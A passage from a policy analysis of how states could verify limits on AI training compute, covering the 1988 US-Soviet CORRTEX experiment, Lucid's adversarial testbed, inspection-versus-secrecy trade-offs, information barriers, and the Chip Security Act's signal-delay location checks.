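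More changed politically. In February 1990 the US government's annual report on Soviet compliance no longer called violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The negotiators completed new verification protocols, and in September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, sixteen years after Nixon had signed it. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the confidence the scientists built made ratification possible. That is plausible, but relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and nobody can tell whether the Senate would have approved the treaty without the experiment.

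Van der Vink and Paine see CORRTEX as a detour from a complete test ban. Both had a stake in seismology, since van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group that had placed seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But they quote Frank Gaffney, a former senior Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that officials opposed to a complete ban regarded the method's limitations "as virtues". Spending time on a method useful only for declared tests helped them resist a ban on all tests. The White House had also rejected a proposal to install twelve seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory.

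On 14 September, the day of the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

A government that chooses which tool to test can therefore influence which agreement looks verifiable. Under the example rule, the two states could run a successful joint test of meters at declared data centres and learn nothing about whether they could find an undeclared one.

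### Lucid's testbed

The nearest AI counterpart is a testbed run by Lucid Computing, the second of the two companies that Amodo describes. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company explains that it is installing its equipment in a government-funded research institute. The institute runs the cluster, controls the attacks on the equipment and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. Lucid builds the system and repairs the flaws. They agree on the rules for publication before testing starts and publish the results, including negative findings.

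Lucid is starting with two servers that hold sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in total, and three claims about where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The attackers will try to replace the software built into the hardware, forge the chips' signed reports, falsify power readings, send data out by hidden routes and physically tamper with the machines.

Within 18 months, Lucid wants to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent, detect when someone moves the chips without permission, and detect network traffic above the approved level. It also promises to repair every serious flaw the tests uncover. The published targets include no detection probability or false alarm rate, and Lucid promises to bound and measure leaks through side channels without saying how much leakage would be acceptable. Even a 10 per cent error would be large when accounting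 for a whole country's computing, because a hidden run could use less than 1 per cent of the country's total for the year.

Lucid says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that it cannot check undeclared computers. No published results or independent evaluation were known by early December 2026. Amodo has also described the testbed, but it works in the same field and has its own pilot. Lucid also has a commercial interest in success. It raised $13 million on 4 November and sells evidence of where AI models run, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

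Even so, separating the builder from the attackers is an improvement on a company's test of its own product. If the institute publishes a serious failure, outsiders will have better reason to believe its later successes. But unlike in 1988, the arrangement does not include the rival. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to accept the findings of a European institute whose attackers it did not choose.

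### Which research rivals can share

Joint testing also has risks, since engineers can learn about a rival's technology by examining its tools. In their April 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered these risks for four kinds of work: verification mechanisms, shared protocols for good practice, common research infrastructure, and tests of what models can do. For each, they asked whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

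They judged verification and protocols to be the less difficult areas. Verification mostly confirms claims a party already makes, so joint work on it doesn't have to teach anyone how to build a stronger model. For example, a method of confirming how much compute a training run used probably doesn't make the model more capable. But some mathematical methods of checking a model could reveal properties its developers did not know about.

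Secrets are harder to protect when the two sides work together on verification. Engineers who build verification into a chip may need detailed knowledge of its design, and inspectors who count chips may also see a site's security systems. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that devices that work independently of the chip's design could avoid some of this exposure. They also warn that a partner could hide a "verification backdoor" in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. To counter this, they suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

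They did not study the benefits of cooperation, so their verdict covers only the risk, not whether the work is worth doing. It also applies better to designing a tool than to attacking one. An engineer who finds a way to forge an H100's signed reports may have learned how to attack every data centre that uses H100s.

### Publishing results without teaching evasion

Open development works well when a tool's security doesn't depend on hiding its design. Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that they published the program that makes the proofs, two programs that check them, and a specification. A suspicious government could inspect all of these or write its own checker.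 It would still need to confirm that the paper, the formal proofs and the running code all describe the same system, because Anthropic does not promise that they do. The method also takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use.

Publication is riskier for a tool that looks for signs of cheating. By reporting which of four disguises fooled the classifier most often, Kimpson also told cheats what to try. But Kimpson also described a second test that defeated that disguise almost every time, and publishing it let other engineers look for its weaknesses. Software developers can often repair a flaw before anyone publishes it, but delaying publication may not help when the flaw is in chips already sold. Yet if the builders keep the flaw secret, a rival who suspects one has to rely on their account of how serious it is.

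Daley proposes to "red-team doubt without publishing an evasion manual". Some tests would be public, and a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust, would carry out the most sensitive. It would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. His proposals, together with the experience of 1988 and Lucid's arrangements, suggest some rules for a credible test:

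1. The parties agree on a threat model before the test. This is a list of what the attacker can do, such as rewrite the host's software or open the server. They also agree on the pass mark and the allowance for error, so that nobody has to explain afterwards why a reading of 160 kilotons complies with a limit of 150.
2. The builder does not choose the attackers, and everyone discloses who is paying. In a test between two states, each side sends its own attackers.
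3. Independent teams repeat the test, on both countries' chips where the tool has to work on both. They report confidence intervals as well as the best estimate.
4. Testers measure leaks over many uses. A single pass-or-fail result may reveal little, but Daley warns that a long series could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially in combination with satellite images or hiring data.
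5. The parties decide before the test what they will publish, and they publish failures too.

A government that can't see the methods has to trust the people who can. Daley accepts that the panel cannot give the parties shared assurance if they distrust its members, its handling of their secrets or its account of the results. Each state could depend less on the panel by taking some of the devices home to examine. Suppose the builder supplies twenty, and the other side picks ten at random to dismantle and installs the rest. If the builder had tampered with two of the twenty, the other side would have a 76 per cent chance of dismantling at least one of those two, though its engineers would still have to recognise the tampering.

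## Agreeing on access without giving away secrets

A host may refuse a device that has passed every joint test, because inspectors could learn more from it than whether the host complies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this risk the main obstacle to limits on weapons. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why such limits are rare, since a state can always show that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and we would still need to explain why states refuse to do so.

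Inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality. If gains today and gains later count equally, it becomes:

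[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the agreement is worth compared with having none, G is what the cheat gains from the new weapon compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side what it can expect to gain.

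Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1, and that monitoring good enough for more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would expose too many of the host's secrets. If G is 30, monitors need at least a 38 per cent chance, so any level between 38 and 60 per cent satisfies both sides. If G is 50, they need at least 88 per cent, so no level satisfies both.

If monitoring revealed only whether the host was complying, the states in this model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could accept more monitoring. Engineers may therefore help an agreement more by stopping a device from leaking secrets than by improving its detection rate.

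Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so limiting air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain objected, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

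In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of that office and the presidential palaces. Senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is hard to test, and Iraq may have had other reasons to resist permanent inspections, since it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

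The superpowers got around this problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later asked for access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership decided that its military was resisting inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. AI companies may also describe embarrassing facts as vital secrets, so governments need their own engineers to judge what an inspection would expose.

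The trade-off does not explain every failure. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and no tool can create that openness.

### Where AI data centres fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology affect how severe the trade-off is. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If they use it everywhere, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies by these properties, some differently in different periods, and compared the classifications with the record of negotiations.

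| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: states reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: states reached almost no agreements |

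Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". In the late 1970s, for example, the superpowers tried to ban weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about other space systems. Relations between the superpowers were also deteriorating, so technology may not have been the decisive obstacle.

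Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI also belongs in the dead zone. Inspectors might need to examine a system's inner workings to learn whether it was military, which could reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

Their verdict applies less well to the example rule. They left the means of production and components such as microprocessors out of their data, so they did not test rules about chips. The rule also covers every run above 10^26 operations, whoever orders it, so nobody has to tell military AI from civilian AI. Inspectors do have to distinguish a very large training run from other work, but the number of chips, their power use and their network traffic can help them do so. In June the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026),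 a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, pointed out that an inspector who finds sarin has found a weapon, whereas an inspector at an AI cluster may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A rule based on the number of operations avoids that judgement, but the number is only a proxy for dangerous capability.

Data centres still have many other uses, so they fit best beside warships and aircraft in the table. Daley similarly places them between missile silos, which satellites can see, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. If this is right, states can probably agree on limited inspections but not open access.

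Two other studies support this more hopeful view. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expected that with enough preparation the difficulties would be no worse than those states had managed in nuclear arms control. He thought this preparation had to include ways to check hardware without exposing private information. Harack and colleagues reached their favourable verdict on data centres even though they assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that treaties might have to cover. They were much less hopeful about AI inside weapons.

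### What an inspector sees through an information barrier

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no. The missile treaty of 1987 led experts to develop a forerunner, a detector that told types of missile apart by the neutrons they emitted (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

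The United States, Russia and the IAEA took the idea further in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The two states wanted the agency to confirm that they had permanently removed some plutonium and highly enriched uranium from their weapons programmes. Some of the plutonium was still in warhead parts, whose shape and exact mass are secret, so inspectors could not examine it directly.

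The engineers solved this by testing a few attributes that the parties had agreed on. Each isotope of plutonium emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a gamma detector can measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 atoms also split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, and a second detector counts these bursts to estimate the mass of plutonium-240. If that mass is 180 grams and the ratio is 0.06, the container holds 3,000 grams of plutonium-239, and the two isotopes together weigh almost 3.2 kg.

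A computer in a shielded box compares such results with agreed limits. One Russian-built prototype required a mass above 2 kg and a ratio below 0.1, which excludes most plutonium from power stations. The inspector sees a green or red light for each test but never the readings. The box shuts down if anyone opens it.

The host has to be sure that the box leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the lights are accurate. Inspectors could first test the box on non-secret plutonium, with the full readings on display, and check that the lights matched. But someone might have built in a hidden switch that turned the lights green whenever the display was off. Engineers never fully solved this problem, especially for equipment that stays in the host's building between visits. A green light also could not show that the plutonium came from a warhead. If a part contained 4 kg, the host could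 have kept back almost half of it and still passed.

In 2002 the three parties declared the work complete. They had drafted a model agreement, but neither state signed one. The governments had not settled which material to submit, and Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin, under whom the project began, had left office. Russian engineers did not demonstrate their prototype to American experts until 2009.

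Britain and Norway began working on the same problem in 2007, in the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The Norwegians had to be able to trust the result without learning how to build a warhead. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, and a box showed a green light if it detected cobalt's gamma rays. The two teams designed the box together and kept it simple, because each would have doubted a box the other had designed alone.

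They also could not completely rule out later tampering, or prove that the first object a host presents as a warhead is real. The UK-Norway Initiative was a research project, and no government was negotiating a treaty that needed the box it developed.

The secured cluster that repeats a sample of a data centre's work is an information barrier for AI, since only the finding leaves the cluster. Companies have begun to use similar arrangements with cooperating partners. In August Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of one of its Gemini models on confidential questions, with Singapore's AI Safety Institute among the partners. The questions stay inside a protected environment, so the company cannot use them to prepare later models for the test.

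### What the records give away

Under the example rule, inspectors would use chip inventories, power data, traffic records and recomputation. Daley warns that such information could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a laboratory organises its training. The table shows what engineers can hide and what they probably cannot.

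| Evidence | What it reveals beyond compliance | What engineers can hide | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Targets for attack or sabotage, dependence on foreign suppliers | Most entries, if inspectors open only a random sample | Total computing power, which the accounts require |
| Power data | When a laboratory runs experiments, how often equipment fails | Detailed readings, if a sealed device analyses them on site | Long busy or idle periods |
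| Traffic records | Customers' questions, how the site divides its work | Content, by hashing, and timing, by sending data on a fixed schedule | The rough scale of the site's connections |
| Recomputation | The model, its code and its training data | Nearly everything, if only a pass or fail leaves the cluster | The pattern of passes and failures |

The host can keep most of an inventory secret by handing over a hash of each entry and later revealing only the entries that inspectors choose. It has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise an inspector who knows the likely sites and chip types could hash every plausible entry and look for matches.

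Engineers can also put an upper limit on what yes-or-no answers reveal. Each answer carries at most one bit of information if its timing reveals nothing more. The 3,200 checks in the earlier example would therefore reveal at most 3,200 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion, so nobody could copy a model this way. But a long series of answers could still show how often a laboratory trains.

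Cryptographers have a stricter way to limit disclosure, the zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the hidden data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) states such a claim as "there is a secret w for which the check D accepts x and w". Under the example rule, x could be the hashes of a site's records, w the records themselves, and D a program that adds up the training compute and checks that the total is below the threshold. The inspector would learn that the total was below 10^26, but not the total itself.

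As with FlashProve, zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computing for routine use. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore relies on repeated recomputation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, which the proofs would replace if they became practical.

Daley wants states to require what he calls "filterability". The system should separate the compliance result from everything else, and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He does not consider it enough to promise that inspectors will ignore what they don't need. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which means giving the verifier only what the check requires. That work measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he acknowledges that this does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a state. No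 filter can limit what a state's own intelligence services learn elsewhere.

### Whether better analysis shrinks the room for agreement

Daley argues that better monitoring tools can make an agreement harder to reach. Software that finds hidden training runs in monitoring data can also find secrets there. The host expects this and restricts what it hands over, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement on that side then use the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host worry more about spying.

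Whether this happens depends on which use of the data improves faster. Suppose inspectors need ten records a month to meet their detection target, and the host can tolerate giving them twelve. New software doubles what each record shows about compliance, so inspectors now need only five. If it also doubles what each record reveals about the host's secrets, the host can tolerate six, and an agreement is still possible. If it triples what each record reveals, the host can tolerate only four, which is fewer than the inspectors need.

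Stored records become a greater risk to the host over time. Inspectors have to find a hidden run within about two weeks for the warning to be useful, but they can search the records for secrets years later with much better software. The host therefore has to weigh the immediate benefit to inspectors against the harm that future searches could do. The records may also reach outsiders. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites DeepSeek, which left a database with more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet.

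There is some historical evidence against Daley. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms possible in the 1970s, after talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles, which moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets. In both accounts, the superpowers reached an agreement once they could observe more. In the test ban talks, the United States also asked for fewer inspections as its seismic data improved.

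Neither example disproves his argument. The Soviet Union could not stop satellites from passing overhead, so it exposed little more by signing. Seismic records reveal little about a state's other secrets. A data centre's records reveal much more, and the host has to agree to hand them over. Daley gives no case in which better analysis ended a negotiation, so his argument is best read as a warning about system design. Future software will have much less to analyse if the host keeps the raw records, gives inspectors only hashes and results, and deletes the records after an agreed period. Letting inspectors take copies home on a promise to delete them would be far riskier, because the host cannot prove that no copy survives.

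### What remains to bargain over

Even with good filters, the two governments have to settle how far inspections go. A later analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored 31 arms control agreements on features including the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, and whether inspections happen automatically or on request. Negotiators can trade all of these terms against each other.

Negotiators would probably start with which sites to cover. Both governments will want to exempt military and intelligence data centres, but either could cheat by hiding a training run in one. Limiting the size of each exempt site would help. If each chip ran at 40 per cent of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, a site with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months for a run of 10^26 operations. Ten such sites working together could finish in about 58 days, so the governments would also have to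 limit the total number of exempt chips. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran involved a similar compromise. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases, where they could have gathered information about targets. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce the number of exemptions.

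Each government may prefer to send its own inspectors, because it trusts them to report a violation, but the host may prefer an international body, which has less reason to spy. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that such bodies played a disproportionately large role in past agreements between adversaries. It still recommends starting with governments that oversee laboratories under bilateral arrangements, while states build an institution for later. An international body would not guarantee secrecy, as the CIA showed when it penetrated the inspections in Iraq. It would also struggle to recruit. The Alva Myrdal Centre's June analysis put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

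The governments could set different frequencies for visits and remote checks. Random checks of hashed records every two weeks would reveal little, so the host could accept many of them, whereas people walking through the building see more each time. When one side requests a visit, its choice of site may reveal what its intelligence services know. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that the two sides also agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure after an anomaly. For example, the host might first repeat the job, then release more detailed power readings, and admit inspectors only if neither step explains the anomaly.

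Finally, each side will want something in return for access. Washington could allow exports of the chips that a Chinese-run cluster would need to check American sites, though this would add to China's computing power. Equal access will also burden the two sides differently. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections while the Soviet Union resisted them. In AI, American companies keep most of their best models secret, while Chinese companies publish many of theirs. American negotiators may therefore care most about what leaves the secured cluster, and Chinese negotiators about who enters their buildings. In one possible exchange, China would accept very strict limits on the cluster's output to protect American models, and the United States would accept fewer visits and more sealed instruments at Chinese sites.

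## Dividing the rule between law, annex and technical manual

Once two governments have agreed on exempt sites, visits and what may leave the secured cluster, lawyers decide whether to put each detail in the main text, in an annex that is easier to amend, or in a technical manual that experts keep up to date. Their choice determines who can change the detail later and how long a change takes. A detail in the main text is the most stable, so the parties can plan around it for years and no official can quietly weaken it, but a mistake there takes the longest to correct.

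### How the Chemical Weapons Convention does it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and has 193 parties, uses all three levels. Its parties have never amended the main text. A third of them must first support holding a special conference to consider an amendment. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it before it takes effect. In the United States, ratification would normally require another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

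Technical changes to the annexes are easier. Any party can send a proposal to the head of the technical secretariat, and an Executive Council of 41 states has 90 days to recommend a decision. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. If a party objects, the annual conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. The secretariat itself revises the working documents that sit below the annexes, such as its handbook on filling in declarations.

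After the Novichok poisonings in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, states proposed adding these nerve agents to the annex that lists chemicals. The changes were not accepted by default, so the annual conference had to decide. It adopted them in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. But Novichok weapons were illegal throughout, because the main text bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The listing added duties to declare the agents and accept inspections. The drafters had put the broad ban in the main text, which is hard to change, and the list in an annex that is easier to update, because it was bound to become outdated.

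They also recognised that some details in an annex are political. The quick procedure does not apply to the rules for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a visit to a site in another, or to the main rules on confidentiality. A state that had accepted a certain depth of access did not want that access increased because it missed a 90-day deadline.

Even the quick procedure is slow compared with the pace of AI development. If the Council and the parties use all the time they have, a change that nobody opposes takes 90 + 90 + 180 days, or almost a year. If training methods improve as fast as in the earlier example, a proposal to halve the 10^26 threshold would produce a limit that is already twice as high as it should be when it takes effect.

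### Using delay to check a location

The US Congress has been dividing a technical rule this way in the Chip Security Act. The bill is meant to stop the smuggling of American AI chips, not to verify a treaty, but a chip inventory under the example rule would need some of the same tools. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that many chips could work together at the speed assumed earlier, they would finish a run of 10^26 operations in under a week. The smuggled chips are scattered and many are probably slower, but inspectors who did not know about them could not account for a country's computing.

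The bill's best-known tool is a location check by signal delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

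maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 km of distance. Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore receives its reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 600 km of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

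A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. Leaving a computer in Johor to forward the signal to China doesn't help, because the signal still has to make the whole trip. To make the chip seem to be in Johor, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key it uses to prove its identity and put that key in a machine there.

The check can also cast suspicion on an honest owner. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and busy networks add delays. If the chip in Johor took 15 milliseconds to reply, the limit would be 2,250 km, which includes Hainan. The server can repeat the check and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only delay a signal. Using more servers also helps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, describes a version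 with a dozen or more servers, in which the chip sends the signals and the delays together fix its position. Anyone relying on that version has to be sure that the host cannot tamper with the timing.

Satellite navigation is a poor alternative because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early technical study by the think tank IAPS, also found measuring signal delay the most promising method. The technical manual should specify how many milliseconds to allow, how often to check and where to put the servers, because the answers change whenever someone lays a new cable.

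### What Congress decides and what it leaves to Commerce

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) puts the duty in the law and leaves most of the technical choices to the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. The final text may differ from this version.

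| Question | What Congress decides | What Commerce decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips? | Exported AI chips for data centres, as classified in the export rules | Regular updates to the definition |
| What must the system detect? | Illegal diversion to countries under a US arms embargo | Whether to add other countries |
| By what method? | Any method that allows "reliable verification" | Site audits, statements by companies, signal delay or something else, with different methods for different regions and companies |
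| What if a check fails? | Nothing specific | Whether companies have to report it |
| Does anyone keep a register? | Permission to keep one | Whether to keep one |
| Can the duty lapse? | Conditions for a waiver, and 30 days' notice to Congress | Whether to grant it |

Congress also sets the deadlines. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, they would fall as follows:

- Late July 2027 (210 days): Commerce reports to Congress on the methods it plans to require.
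- Late September 2027 (270 days): it publishes draft regulations.
- End of 2027 (one year): it issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a security mechanism.
- End of 2028 (two years): it reports on possible improvements, and repeats this every year for three years.
- Up to two years after an assessment: it may require the improvements.

The first improved mechanisms might therefore not be required until the end of 2030. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 was faster and more specific, giving Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares it with the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but readers can easily confirm the changes from the texts.

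The June text gave Commerce still more discretion. The March text required chips to have a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable", and the final rule had to require companies to report failed checks. Under the June text, the mechanism had to go only as far as Commerce recommended, and Commerce could choose whether to include the reporting duty. Smuggled chips would probably stop responding to checks, and without that duty, this might not prompt an investigation.

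The bill itself sets some technical details. Commerce must use techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so a better method invented six months later has to wait for the slower procedure for improvements. The bill also doesn't oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to a chip. These limits let manufacturers plan with more confidence, but engineers may have to rely on software for the location check, and software could be less secure against someone who has the chip in hand.

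Rehman makes two further criticisms that apply to treaties. First, the bill allows "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random, so a smuggler who knows the date can borrow chips to replace missing ones or hide others. Commerce could correct this in its regulations without going back to Congress. Second, the register of chips should be compulsory, because it could later help verify a treaty. The register would be a useful but partial start, since the bill does not cover chips inside the United States or those that China designs and makes for itself.

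"Reliable verification" also has no numerical threshold. Commerce will have to decide whether it means, for example, finding half of all diverted chips within a year or 90 percent within a month, and the text does not require Commerce to publish its target.

### Whether chip tracking is feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' lobby, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, belongs to the association. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia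 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster wants the bill to pass and the association wanted to stop it, so neither is neutral. Independent research supports Foster on the basic method. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. Infobae (2026) reports that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that signal delay was also the cheapest of the bill's options. It also cites MIT Technology Review's view that signal delay is the hardest to evade. CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen set out to establish what location checks can and cannot do.

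Nvidia's own conduct has since weakened the association's case. In December 2025 it introduced software called Fleet Intelligence. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. In October 2026 the company was still telling MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was insignificant, Infobae reports. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which rent out AI chips, to use the software. The software can track chips for US government audits, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland.

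The two claims also contradict each other less than they seem to, because they concern different chip owners. Tracking the chips of a customer who wants to keep buying from Nvidia is feasible now, but it is harder to track a chip whose owner has an engineering team and weeks alone with it, and nobody has published a detection rate for that case. Legislators who hear "feasible" from one expert and "infeasible" from another should ask both which attacker they are assuming and how many false alarms they would accept. Under the bill, Commerce would ask such questions only after Congress had enacted the requirement.

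The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching the bill to the annual defence bill has inhibited debate about it. That is a reasonable complaint about a technical measure, because legislators will vote on the whole package. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and a separate bill could easily have failed.

By mid-November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, and the Trump administration had commented on some of the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the required lawmakers to approve all three. Eastland reported the next day that the bills had changed little and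 that leaders expected to release the package within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package. If enacted, the Chip Security Act would only help officials find a diverted chip, not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill on operating licences next year.

### Twelve million units of processing performance

A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, the check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore distinguishes checks on where a chip is, who has access to it and what they use it for.

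In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a regulation. It requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

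TPP measures a chip's top speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It handles 16-bit numbers at half that speed, which gives the same TPP. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750 H100s or H200s.

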